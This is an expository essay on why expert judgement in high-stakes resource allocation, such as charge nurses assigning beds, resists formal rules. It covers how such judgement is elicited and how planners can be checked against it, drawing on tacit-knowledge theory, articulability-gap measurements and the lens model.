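# Tacit expert knowledge in high-stakes resource allocation: why it resists formal rules, how it is elicited, and how AI planners can be checked against it

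## What an allocation decision contains and what experts leave unsaid

Resource allocation means deciding who or what receives something scarce, such as a hospital bed, a donor organ, a rescue team or a nurse's time. On a labour ward, the charge nurse makes these decisions. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, she coordinates about 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms at once. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes how she assigns nurses to patients and patients to beds, and sends technicians to surgeries. If the floor gets too busy, she can postpone a scheduled induction, call in more staff, pull a nurse out of triage or take patients herself. She reads each patient's clinical status from a handwritten whiteboard. In *Robots join the care team* (2020), an interview by Beckman, Shah and colleagues, the obstetrician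 Neel Shah compared her to an air traffic controller, but said that at most American hospitals her equipment is a pen and a piece of paper.

Much of what she weighs isn't recorded on any form. Shah's simplest example is that many caesareans on a Monday lead to a shortage of postpartum beds on Thursday, because those patients stay four days. Meyers (2019), in *Charge Nurse Expertise*, collected many more examples by interviewing eleven charge nurses at five American hospitals. They worked on general medical and surgical wards, so their patients differ from those in Boston, but the task of matching nurses to patients is much the same. The nurses kept in mind which colleague hates eye injuries, which one used to work in a hospice and is at ease with the dying, who needed practice with a chest tube before finishing her training, and which patient had worn out the previous day's nurse. One wondered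 how a computer would ever know that a nurse had phoned in crying. All eleven had learned to make assignments on the job, from another charge nurse and by trial and error.

### The problem in symbols

Operations researchers write this kind of decision as an optimisation problem. Let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if patient $i$ gets resource $j$, and 0 if not. Let $b_{ij}$ be the benefit the patient would get from it, $w_i$ the weight that a unit of benefit to that patient carries, $a_{ij}$ the amount of the resource the patient would use up, and $C_j$ the amount available. Then the problem is:

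$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i \sum_j w_i\, b_{ij}\, x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij}\, x_{ij} \le C_j \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

The task is to choose the plan with the largest weighted total benefit from those that stay within the available resources. Deadlines, legal rules and the order in which things must happen are further constraints.

Suppose two patients need the same intensive-care bed. The first would gain 5 life-years from it and the second 4. A doctor who weights the patients equally gives the bed to the first. A doctor who gives the second patient a weight of 1.3, perhaps because she has waited longer, values her gain at 5.2 and gives her the bed. But a doctor who weights them equally and judges that the second patient would gain 5.2 years rather than 4 would also give her the bed. Someone who sees only which patient got the bed can't tell which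 of these last two doctors made the decision.

Gombolay and colleagues wrote out the Boston ward's allocation problem formally. Ten lines of constraints require, among other things, that every stage of labour have a nurse and a room and that no room hold two patients at once. The objective, the thing to optimise, is only a symbol for an unspecified function. They gave two reasons for not simply handing the problem to a solver. The first was size. On their figures, with three stages of labour per patient and a 12-hour shift cut into 72 steps, a plan contains about 130,000 yes-or-no choices. (Their count of the possible combinations is far larger than this implies, because they multiplied the numbers of variables instead of adding them.) The second was that nobody knew what function the nurses were optimising. Better algorithms might help with the size of the problem, but they would not supply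 the missing function. Gombolay and colleagues note that experts are good at naming the features they look at but have more trouble describing how they reason about them.

The weights are an obvious place to look for unstated judgement. *Nurse-Patient Assignments*, an interview study of 14 charge nurses on 11 units, found that they put "best care" above everything, while also trying to treat nurses equitably and get the unit's work done. This roughly ranks the goals, but it doesn't specify how much unfairness to a nurse is acceptable for a small gain in care. In Meyers's interviews, safe care was the goal mentioned most often, but when she asked which goal wins in a conflict, a fair spread of the workload came first, with safe care close behind. Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but their answers are a reason to be wary of inferring a goal's weight from how often someone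 mentions it.

The constraints are less firm than they look. In the Boston model, a nurse can care for at most two patients, or one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. But the charge nurse can also call someone in or delay an induction, so $C_j$ is partly her own decision. Other limits don't appear in a headcount. In *What factors influence midwives to provide obstetric high dependency care*, a midwife considering whether a very ill woman could stay on the delivery suite said she would need a colleague who could manage central venous pressure lines, and that not all of them could. A roster with enough midwives might still have nobody with the skills this patient needs.

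Somebody also has to read the case, turning a patient into the numbers $b_{ij}$ and $a_{ij}$ before any optimising can start. Hospitals often use an acuity score for this, a rating of how much nursing a patient needs. One of Meyers's charge nurses described two patients who both scored 6. The first had three chest tubes and a feeding tube. The second was pulling at his drips and had a security guard. To her, the first was a physical 6 and the second an emotional 6, and the two meant different work for a nurse. *It's not just about the numbers* (Allen, Jacob and colleagues, 2023), a study of hospital staffing in England and Wales, describes a starker case, in which a ward manager had three mental health patients who each needed one-to-one care. The official workload tool took no account of that and showed green, as though she had staff to spare.

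Finally, experts may leave the exceptions to their rules unsaid, which is perhaps the most frustrating omission for a programmer. The nurses Meyers interviewed agreed that a nurse should normally get yesterday's patients back, for continuity. They dropped the rule when the patient or the nurse asked for a change, or when keeping it would leave one nurse with four discharges in a shift. Some patients were also "one-and-done", so draining that no nurse should have them twice in a row. A programmer could add each of these exceptions as another constraint, but can't easily get the full list, because a nurse may only think of an exception when she meets a patient who calls for it.

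### Tacit, unrecorded and withheld

Conner-Simons (2016), in *MIT robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, reported that the Boston researchers had found a few workers in both factories and hospitals who were extremely good at scheduling but couldn't easily pass the skill on. What such people have is usually called tacit knowledge. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, and its best-known formulation is in his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example is that people can pick out an acquaintance's face in a crowd without being able to say which features they recognized. For allocation, a workable definition is whatever a person can use in judging or acting but cannot fully state. The word "fully" matters because charge nurses can tell an interviewer a great deal.

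Gilbert Ryle had drawn a related distinction, between knowing *how* to do something and knowing *that* something is the case, in a 1945 lecture to the Aristotelian Society in London. He argued against the idea that skill consists of consulting true statements and then acting on them. People can consult a rule well or badly (they can pick the wrong rule, or apply it to a case it doesn't fit), so if all skill worked this way, they would need a second rule for consulting the first, a third for consulting the second, and so on without end. To act at all, they must at some point be able to apply a rule competently without consulting another. If Ryle is right, charge nurses would need some competence of their own to use even a perfect manual.

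The two distinctions overlap, but Ryle's is about what skill is, and Polanyi's is about what people can put into words. For example, a person may know *that* the woman across the street is their neighbour and still be unable to say how they know.

*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), by the sociologist Harry Collins, divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first, *relational* tacit knowledge, is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. The Monday caesareans are an example, since Shah needed only a couple of sentences to explain them.

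*Somatic* tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to describe how, like balancing on a bicycle. The nearest equivalent in allocation is probably the trained eye, though noticing is less obviously bodily than cycling. *Identifying factors that nurses consider in the decision-making process*, based on interviews with ten nurses, reports that experienced nurses quickly notice subtle changes in a patient. A nurse who moves someone up the queue because he "looks wrong" may be unable to explain further. Collins thinks scientists could in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit, and sensors could conceivably detect some of what the nurse notices.

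*Collective* tacit knowledge is located in a society, like the rules of a living language, and Collins currently sees no way to make it explicit. A ward's sense of fairness may be a small-scale example. Its staff share an understanding of when "I want my patients back" is a good reason and when it's just a complaint, and that understanding changes as people leave and join.

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, calls the relational kind the key to distinguishing the three kinds of tacit knowledge. The distinction also matters in practice, because an interviewer with enough patience could draw out a good part of what a charge nurse leaves unsaid if most of it is relational, but interviewing her alone may not capture it if most of it is collective.

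Knowledge can also look tacit to an outsider when it is merely unrecorded or deliberately withheld. A matron told Allen and colleagues that when she and her colleagues make a decision about staff in one area, nobody writes it down and nobody has to approve it. She could presumably have dictated the reason at the time. A charge nurse, by contrast, may know exactly why a certain colleague never gets the sickest patients, and prefer to keep the reason out of a database that the colleague's manager can open. On the blog Commoncog's reading, Collins's relational category includes both people who don't *want* to make their knowledge explicit and people who don't know how. Anyone building a planner does better to keep these cases separate, because the remedies differ. A text box on the assignment form might capture the matron's reason, but learning the charge nurse's takes confidentiality and trust.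 Neither remedy helps someone who can't put what she sees into words.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists encountered these difficulties in the 1970s, when they began building expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines these as programs that apply substantial knowledge of a specific area to solving problems. Dendral identified organic compounds from mass-spectrometry data, Prospector helped geologists look for minerals, and R1 configured computer systems. Many such programs ran on hand-written rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and writing the rules required getting knowledge from experts. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes a new kind of specialist, the knowledge engineer, and lists acquiring experts' knowledge as one of the important technical problems of the work, along with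 representing and using it.

The typical procedure was slow. The engineer interviewed the expert, wrote rules, tested them on some cases, showed the expert the mistakes and repeated the process. The field called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter that traces the phrase to Feigenbaum, lists several problems under that name, including the basic one that some tasks have no human expert to interview. By 1986 the problem had its own research community, and a workshop meant for about 40 specialists drew some 120 papers. In the same year Bobrow and colleagues compared the inflated expectations of the time with the results of actual projects, and offered guidelines for choosing applications more carefully.

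Elicitation is any systematic way of recovering what an expert knows or values, such as interviewing. The Boston team began with a traditional approach, in which a graduate student spent most of two years shadowing Shah and the charge nurses to learn which features of a situation they attend to. The team then had nurses run a simulated ward, recorded what they did, and trained a program on the record instead of asking the nurses for rules.

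A *planner* is any system that proposes or makes allocations, whether it solves the optimisation problem directly, learns from past decisions or is a language model. The *objective* is the quantity that the best plan maximises, such as expected life-years gained. A *constraint* is a limit that any plan must respect, such as the number of beds, a deadline or a law. A *policy* is a rule, written or learned, that gives an allocation for every situation. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, write it as a function $\pi: S \rightarrow A$ from situations to actions. A *demonstration* is a recorded expert decision that serves as training data. In their notation it is a pair $(s, a)$, which would include the ward as the nurse found it and what she did next, but not her reason.

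Whether a planner *should* copy the experts' judgement is a separate question from whether anyone can recover it from what they say, from the choices they make between cases, or from pairs like these. Shah remarked that charge nurses do the job in very different ways, even from one shift to the next in the same hospital. Unless those ways all work equally well, some are worse than others, and a faithful copy of a poor one is still poor. Even if the judgement is good and the copy matches every decision on record, the copy may not hold up when conditions change, such as when the ward loses five rooms or the hospital rewrites its rules. The two doctors with the intensive-care bed agreed about one pair of patients, one because of the weight given to a consideration and the other because of an estimate. They may disagree about the next pair, and a planner that has learned from the first doctor's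 decisions as if they were the second's could propose something that neither would endorse.

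## Why expert judgement resists being written as rules

A persistent interviewer could recover some of what a charge nurse leaves unsaid. The argument that something would always be missing rests on four claims. The first is that experts act on cues they can't report. The second is that applying any rule takes judgement, so no list of its exceptions can be complete. The third is that experts haven't settled how to weigh some trade-offs until a case forces them to decide. The fourth is that some standards belong to a community, and no single member knows them in full. These claims come from different fields, all have met objections, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

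### Cues that experts cannot report

When the psychologist Gary Klein began studying fire officers in 1985, the first chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," and said he just followed protocol (ShadowBox Training, *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, 2025).

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 emergencies, nearly all of them fires. Officers at a fire allocate resources by deciding where crews and equipment go. Each officer described an incident from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and asked about every point at which the officer could have done at least two different things. Officers compared options at 18 of these 156 decision points, just under 12%. At 127 they recognised the situation as typical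 of a kind they knew well, and so knew what to do. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

Klein and his colleagues named this recognition-primed decision-making. On their account, an officer who has been to hundreds of house fires no longer remembers them separately. They have merged into a prototype that includes the usual layouts and responses. When a new fire matches the prototype, the officer acts on the usual response without looking for another. The central claim of Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short later summary, is that experience makes the first option a person considers a plausible one.

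A fire that doesn't match can be just as informative. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the seat of the fire, but it had less effect than he expected. He noticed the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense.

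Klein and colleagues also looked for "if x, do y" rules and found none that a complete novice could have followed safely. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice, but the hard part is recognizing when it is about to collapse.

The percentages are less certain than they appear. The officers rarely saw themselves as choosing, so the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives and sometimes suggest one. They did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. Officers also relied less on recognition and deliberated more when a fire was unfamiliar. At an oil pumping station fire that took almost a week to control, they weighed options at 8 of 22 decision points, nearly always in a group, compared with 10 of 134 elsewhere. A committee planning next month's rota probably decides more like the officers at the pumping station than those at the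 burning house, so it may be able to report more of its reasons.

An officer who credits a sixth sense knows that he can't explain his judgement. But Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often give confident explanations that are wrong. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

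Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused a choice like that, rather than by recalling what went on in their heads. In one direct test, women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, while the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. Their estimates correlated .94 with the true effects on their ratings of her intelligence, but −.31 with the effects on how much they liked her. A second group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect someone. Their guesses correlated .98 with the true effects on the intelligence ratings and were about as poor as the readers' estimates for the other ratings.

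Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the reliability of a verbal report depends on what researchers ask for and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task or describe it straight afterwards. They do badly when asked *why* they did something, because the answer may never have passed through their attention. The question about the stockings asked for a reason, and a person who has seen only one arrangement has nothing to compare it with. Other critics reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Their subjects were mostly students and shoppers, with no particular expertise in the choices they made.

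The reply helps less with experts than with novices, though. Ericsson and Simon accepted that when a skill becomes automatic, its intermediate steps stop reaching attention, and the fire officers' recognition looks like a clear example. A better objection is that somebody else may be able to state a cue the expert can't report, after studying what the expert did. The officer in the burning house couldn't name his cue, but Klein and his colleagues identified it as heat, sound and the effect of water no longer going together as they do in an ordinary house fire. Researchers now also use language models to identify such cues.

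### Rules that need judgement to apply

Even if an interviewer recovered every cue and wrote them all into a rulebook, someone would still have to apply it, which is where Ryle's regress begins. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known version of this problem. A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misread the explanation too. On Wittgenstein's view, 1002 is correct because of the shared practice of people who use the rule, and no wording could settle this alone. The charge nurses' rule about giving a nurse yesterday's patients has the same weakness, because applying it depends on what the ward counts as a good reason for an exception.

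The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied this idea to computers. He argued that everyday rules hold only if other things are equal, and that each item in a list of those other things would need the same proviso. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart wrote that beginners follow rules about features they can recognize without experience, while experts no longer follow rules and respond to whole situations.

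*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Daniel Ho, one of its co-authors, on food-safety inspectors. Inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review among the inspectors reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules did not.

Exceptions to a rule may be worth collecting even if they are endless in principle. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, agree that organisations tend to write down what to do and leave out the cases where doing it went wrong. They propose asking workers about failures they remember. Their example is a customer-service rule to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution. A worker might remember a customer who got more upset when shown empathy, because he wanted to know how much his refund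 would be. Comparing this failure with the successes shows that the right response depends on whether the customer needs acknowledgement or a remedy. An AI system can then check which one the customer needs before acting, and pass the case to a person if it can't tell.

Li and Zhao offer this as a proposal for others to test. They accept that a list of exceptions may stop growing only because no new kind of case has come up yet. A hospital could still use such a list if it covered most shifts and staff had a sensible way of handling the rest. Even if the philosophical argument is right that something has to apply the rule without consulting another rule, a trained machine could do this, as long as it applies "good reason" roughly as the ward's staff do.

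### Trade-offs with no weight until a case forces one

In the standard optimisation problem, each patient's weight $w_i$ has to exist before the case arrives. But many psychologists and behavioural economists think people often construct their preferences on the spot. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price, and say whether they would pay it for items such as a bottle of wine or a cordless keyboard. Students with high digits then bid much more for the same items. Yet the bids were orderly relative to one another, and nearly everyone bid more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

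Schilbach's MIT lecture *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (2020) pairs this experiment with Nisbett and Wilson's paper. The two findings suggest different reasons why a nurse might be unable to tell an interviewer how much unfairness to a colleague she would accept for a small gain in care. She may have a weight that she can't see, or she may not have one yet because she has never faced the question in quite that form.

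Yuan's *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) builds a theory of expertise on the second possibility. In this theory, experts hold several professional commitments $I$, such as efficiency and craftsmanship, which the constraints $C$ of a situation bring into conflict. The result is a tension $T = f(C, I)$, which the expert resolves into a value $V = g(T)$, and that value determines the action $A = h(V)$. The weight therefore emerges from the situation, whereas the optimisation problem needs it as an input.

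This theory is purely conceptual, and it contains a good objection to the claim it supports. Yuan holds that repeated conflicts settle into stable priorities. If so, a nurse with 20 years' experience may have a weight to report even if she had none in her first year. Students bidding on an unfamiliar keyboard are a poor guide to someone who trades off the same two goals every week, although even practised people may answer the same question differently on different days. Where there is no prior weight, a hospital can still choose one and write it down as a usable rule, though its staff might reasonably object to the choice.

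### Standards that belong to a community

One nurse's answers may miss what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. With Martin Kusch, he distinguished actions that people can do the same way every time from actions that depend on how their social group currently understands them. Writing a genuine love letter is the second kind, and a template that everybody used would defeat the purpose. A ward's standard of a fair rota may also depend partly on the group.

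But newcomers do learn such standards, largely by watching which decisions their colleagues accept. If people can learn a standard from examples, a statistical model might too, even if nobody in the group could state it. The model would be a kind of formula, but nobody could read it as a rule. Researchers can then compare the model's predictions with those of the written criteria to estimate roughly how much the criteria leave out.

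### Measuring what stated criteria miss

Spangher and colleagues made this comparison using 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts, with 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. They used decisions people had already made rather than asking for new ratings. These included whether a conference accepted a paper, which articles a newspaper put on its homepage, and how many upvotes a joke got on Reddit.

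They then built three kinds of model, each with more to go on than the last:

- The *programs* model uses only checks that a computer can run. For a change to some software, one check is whether tests that used to fail now pass.
- The *stated criteria* model adds criteria in plain English, which a language model applies to each text. For a mathematical proof, one criterion is that every inference is warranted.
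- The *full* model is a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that the researchers trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, so it can also pick up patterns that nobody has described.

The articulability gap is the amount by which the full model predicts people's judgements better than the stated criteria do.

The measure of prediction is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take a story at random from those that did well with readers, $x^+$, and another from those that didn't, $x^-$. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the successful story the higher score, $s$:

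$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

Guessing gets .5 and a perfect model gets 1, so only the part above .5 reflects any ability to predict.

One of the tasks was to predict upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt. The full model's AUC was .792, and the stated criteria reached .665. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is therefore:

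$$\frac{.665 - .5}{.792 - .5} = \frac{.165}{.292} \approx 57\%$$

The gap is the other 43% of what the full model can predict. Programs alone scored .609, or about 37%.

Stories are one of the harder cases. Spangher and colleagues put the articulable share at 85% or more in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, although it fell to 72% on one coding task and 74% on one in mathematics. Stated criteria such as misdirection captured about 85% of what was predictable about joke upvotes, though the researchers had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain.

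The gap also depended on who was judging. The median was .022 when experts picked a few winners from a large pool, as a prize jury does, .044 when a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each item, and .047 when a crowd voted. Experts' picks were also the hardest for any model to predict, which leaves less room for a gap. In academic peer review, stated criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Gaps tended to be larger when more people were judging (a rank correlation of .46 across 28 tasks), which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge but leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained. A charge nurse or a transplant committee resembles a gatekeeper or a jury more than a crowd, so if these results carry over to allocation at all, they point towards the smaller gaps.

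### Whether better criteria would close the gap

Perhaps the researchers simply hadn't found the right criteria. To check, they kept adding more. On story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from .607 to .665, and the curve was levelling off at about .668. They then estimated the value of the criteria they had missed, using capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the latest net still brings up many new species, there must be plenty left in the lake. Let $\mu$ be the share of the latest proposed criteria that were new, and $G$ the gain in AUC from the search. The estimate of what remains is:

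$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For stories, $G$ was .015 and $\mu$ was .367, which gives about .009. This is far too little to close a gap of .127.

The estimate was too low. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria from other researchers' search methods, the score for stories rose to .703, a gain about four times as large as estimated. Allowing for criteria still undiscovered raises the score to .712 and the articulable share from 57% to about 73%. Across 13 tasks, the same correction cut the average unstated share from 38% to 21%. It left essentially no gap on two of them, predicting the BBC's most-read articles and predicting which public comments led to a change in a regulation.

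Rewording the criteria raised the AUC by at most .05, using a better language model to apply them would have raised it by about .03 at most, and combining the scores in other ways made no difference. However, the criteria came from existing rubrics and guidance or from language models. No working editor or reviewer wrote any for the study, and an expert's own list might do better.

The full model may also have learned things unrelated to taste. The time and order of posting alone predicted story upvotes with an AUC of .829, better than the full model did from the text. One version of Spangher and colleagues' story gap already controlled for dozens of other irrelevant features, and controlling for timing as well cut it from .097 to .037. A less drastic control, comparing only stories from a similar point in the posting order, shrank the gap by about 30%.

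In their most revealing check, the researchers had a language model write a 60-word description of each story without knowing how readers had voted, then trained a new model on the descriptions alone. The new model recovered 77% of the advantage that the full text had over the stated criteria. Descriptions of particular stories can therefore convey most of what the criteria missed, although what the language model included may itself reflect some unstated judgement. The gap looks like knowledge that is easier to convey case by case than in a general rule, which is a serious problem for the view that nobody could put it into words.

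### What choosing by stated criteria loses

A difference in predictive accuracy can also change which option a system picks. When the full model and the stated criteria favoured different items in a group, people chose the full model's item more often, by 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes and 4.4 to 1 for citations of academic papers.

Spangher and colleagues then had language models write 18 new responses to each prompt, mixed in the human ones, and ranked the pool by the full model and by the stated criteria. The full model's top response came at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by stated criteria, while the top response by stated criteria came only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. So choosing by the full model kept more of the stated qualities than choosing by stated criteria kept of the unstated ones. For one prompt about a necromancer, the top response by stated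 criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. The full model's top response was a first-person account with no dialogue.

The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Their evidence is indirect, because they neither asked human readers to judge the new texts nor trained a model to maximise either score. The loss might be larger or smaller for a planner that searched thousands of possible rosters for the one that scores best on a written checklist.

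The 42 tasks are creative and technical, and every item is a text. None involves allocating beds, organs or rescue teams. The gap is the part of a shared preference that the full model could predict and the criteria could not. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that this gap is tacit knowledge, and they have ruled out only some of the other explanations. To repeat the study on a hospital ward, researchers would need thousands of past assignments and what the charge nurse knew when she made each one, much of which is never recorded. A model trained on those assignments could also pick up the ward's equivalent of posting time, a habit that predicts the ward's decisions well but has nothing to do with good care.

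## When an unstated judgement is worth copying

The part of a charge nurse's judgement that written rules leave out may be skill, noise or bias, and only skill is worth copying. Suppose she moves a patient closer to the nurses' station and can't say why. If patients who worry her in this way deteriorate more often than others with the same chart, she is using skill. If she would have decided differently an hour later, with the patient's condition unchanged, at least part of her decision is noise, meaning variation unrelated to the case. Bias is a consistent error, such as underestimating how ill quiet patients are.

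Researchers can detect noise without knowing the right answer by presenting the same case twice and checking whether the judgement changes. People choosing between hypothetical kidney patients sometimes reverse themselves when they see the same pair again. To separate skill from bias, researchers also need to know what happened to the patients afterwards. Training a planner on thousands of past decisions will average out much of the noise, but the planner will learn consistent bias along with consistent skill, because both appear as patterns in the record.

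Some judgements cannot be checked against outcomes. If a doctor counts a year of a child's life for more than a year of her grandfather's, nothing that later happens to either of them can show that the weight was right. Evidence about outcomes therefore helps mainly to check estimates, such as the benefit $b_{ij}$ that a patient would get from a bed, and much less to check the weights $w_i$.

### The lens model

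Psychologists have a standard way of working out how much of a person's judgement is skill. It comes from Egon Brunswik, who pointed out that a judgement and the thing being judged can both be described in terms of the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the mathematics. Imagine a doctor who reads the files of several hundred intensive-care patients and estimates how long each will live. Each file contains cues $X_1, \dots, X_k$, such as age and blood pressure. A statistician fits one linear model to the doctor's estimates, $Y_s$, and another to how long the patients actually lived, $Y_e$:

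$$Y_s = \sum_{j} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s, \qquad Y_e = \sum_{j} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e$$

The $\beta$s are the weights on the cues, and the $\varepsilon$s are what each model fails to explain. The doctor's accuracy is then:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r$, her *achievement*, is the correlation between her estimates and actual survival.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between actual survival and the predictions of the model fitted to it. It is high when the cues in the file are informative.
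- $R_s$ is the correlation between the doctor's estimates and the predictions of the model fitted to *them*. Researchers usually call it consistency.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when she weights the cues about as she should.
- $C$ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is above zero if the patients she rates higher than her usual weights imply also tend to outlive what their files suggest.

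The two square roots measure how much variation each model leaves unexplained.

Let $G = .9$, $R_e = .8$ and $R_s = .7$. If $C = 0$, the doctor's achievement is $.9 \times .8 \times .7 = .50$. Psychologists use the term bootstrapping for replacing her with a linear model of her own estimates. The model applies her weights the same way every time, so $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term disappears. Achievement rises to $G R_e = .72$, even though the model is built only from her estimates.

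The model also discards whatever she knew that a weighted sum of the cues can't express. If $C = .5$, this knowledge adds $.5 \times .6 \times .71 = .21$ to her score, which brings her to about .72, level with the model. The break-even value of $C$ comes from setting the doctor's score equal to the model's:

$$C^{*} = \frac{G R_e}{\sqrt{1-R_e^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R_s}{1+R_s}}$$

In this case the threshold for $C$ is .504. If the doctor's consistency were .9, replacing her would reduce accuracy once $C$ exceeded .28. If her consistency stayed at .7 but the file predicted survival poorly, with $R_e = .5$, the threshold would be .22. Knowledge from outside the model is therefore worth most where the records are poor, as they often are on a ward.

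A doctor who relies on something missing from the file will have a low $R_s$ even if she never changes her mind about a patient, so $1 - R_s$ does not measure the amount of noise. If her $C$ is near zero, the unexplained part of her judgement is mostly noise when she gives different answers to the same file, and more likely bias when she gives the same answer. A bias can also lower $G$, when she consistently gives a recorded cue the wrong weight.

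A high $C$ also doesn't show where her knowledge comes from. She may combine recorded cues in a way that a weighted sum misses, for example by worrying about low blood pressure only in young patients. A more flexible model trained on her decisions could learn to do the same. But if she is responding to a patient's colour and nobody recorded it, no model trained on the files can fully learn that skill.

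### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl started a long debate in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about 20 studies comparing people's forecasts with those of simple formulas. Most of the people were clinical psychologists, who predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas did at least as well in all but one study, though Kahneman and Klein note in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

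William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with clinicians in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%, so ties were common. Formulas have a weaker record in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found them rarely superior to clinical judgement. No rule it covered both missed fewer diagnoses than the clinicians and ruled out the disease in more people.

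Lewis Goldberg's 1970 study is the classic demonstration of bootstrapping. He gave 29 clinical psychologists the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and asked whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He built a linear model of each psychologist's judgements from the 11 scores in the profiles. In 26 of the 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it was copied from. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is noise in the psychologists' judgements.

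Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), asked whether these models did well because they had captured the experts' weights. For each of several tasks he and Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights, keeping only the sign of each weight sensible, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the average correlations with the true outcome in four of the tasks:

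| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, or better, and equal weights did better still. The models' success is therefore good evidence that the judges were noisy, but not that their weights contained any special knowledge. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing which factors to look at and knowing whether each factor raises or lowers the prediction, but bad at combining them. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease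 and then rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had coded did predict it.

If this carries over to hospital beds, a nurse is better at noticing that a patient "looks wrong" than at combining that observation with other information. A planner should then use her observation as an input to a formula instead of copying her final decisions.

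Dawes knew of one published exception to bootstrapping, in which experts beat the models built from their own judgements. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the new models beat the officers whose judgements they were built from. Whether an expert outperforms a model can therefore depend on how well the model is built.

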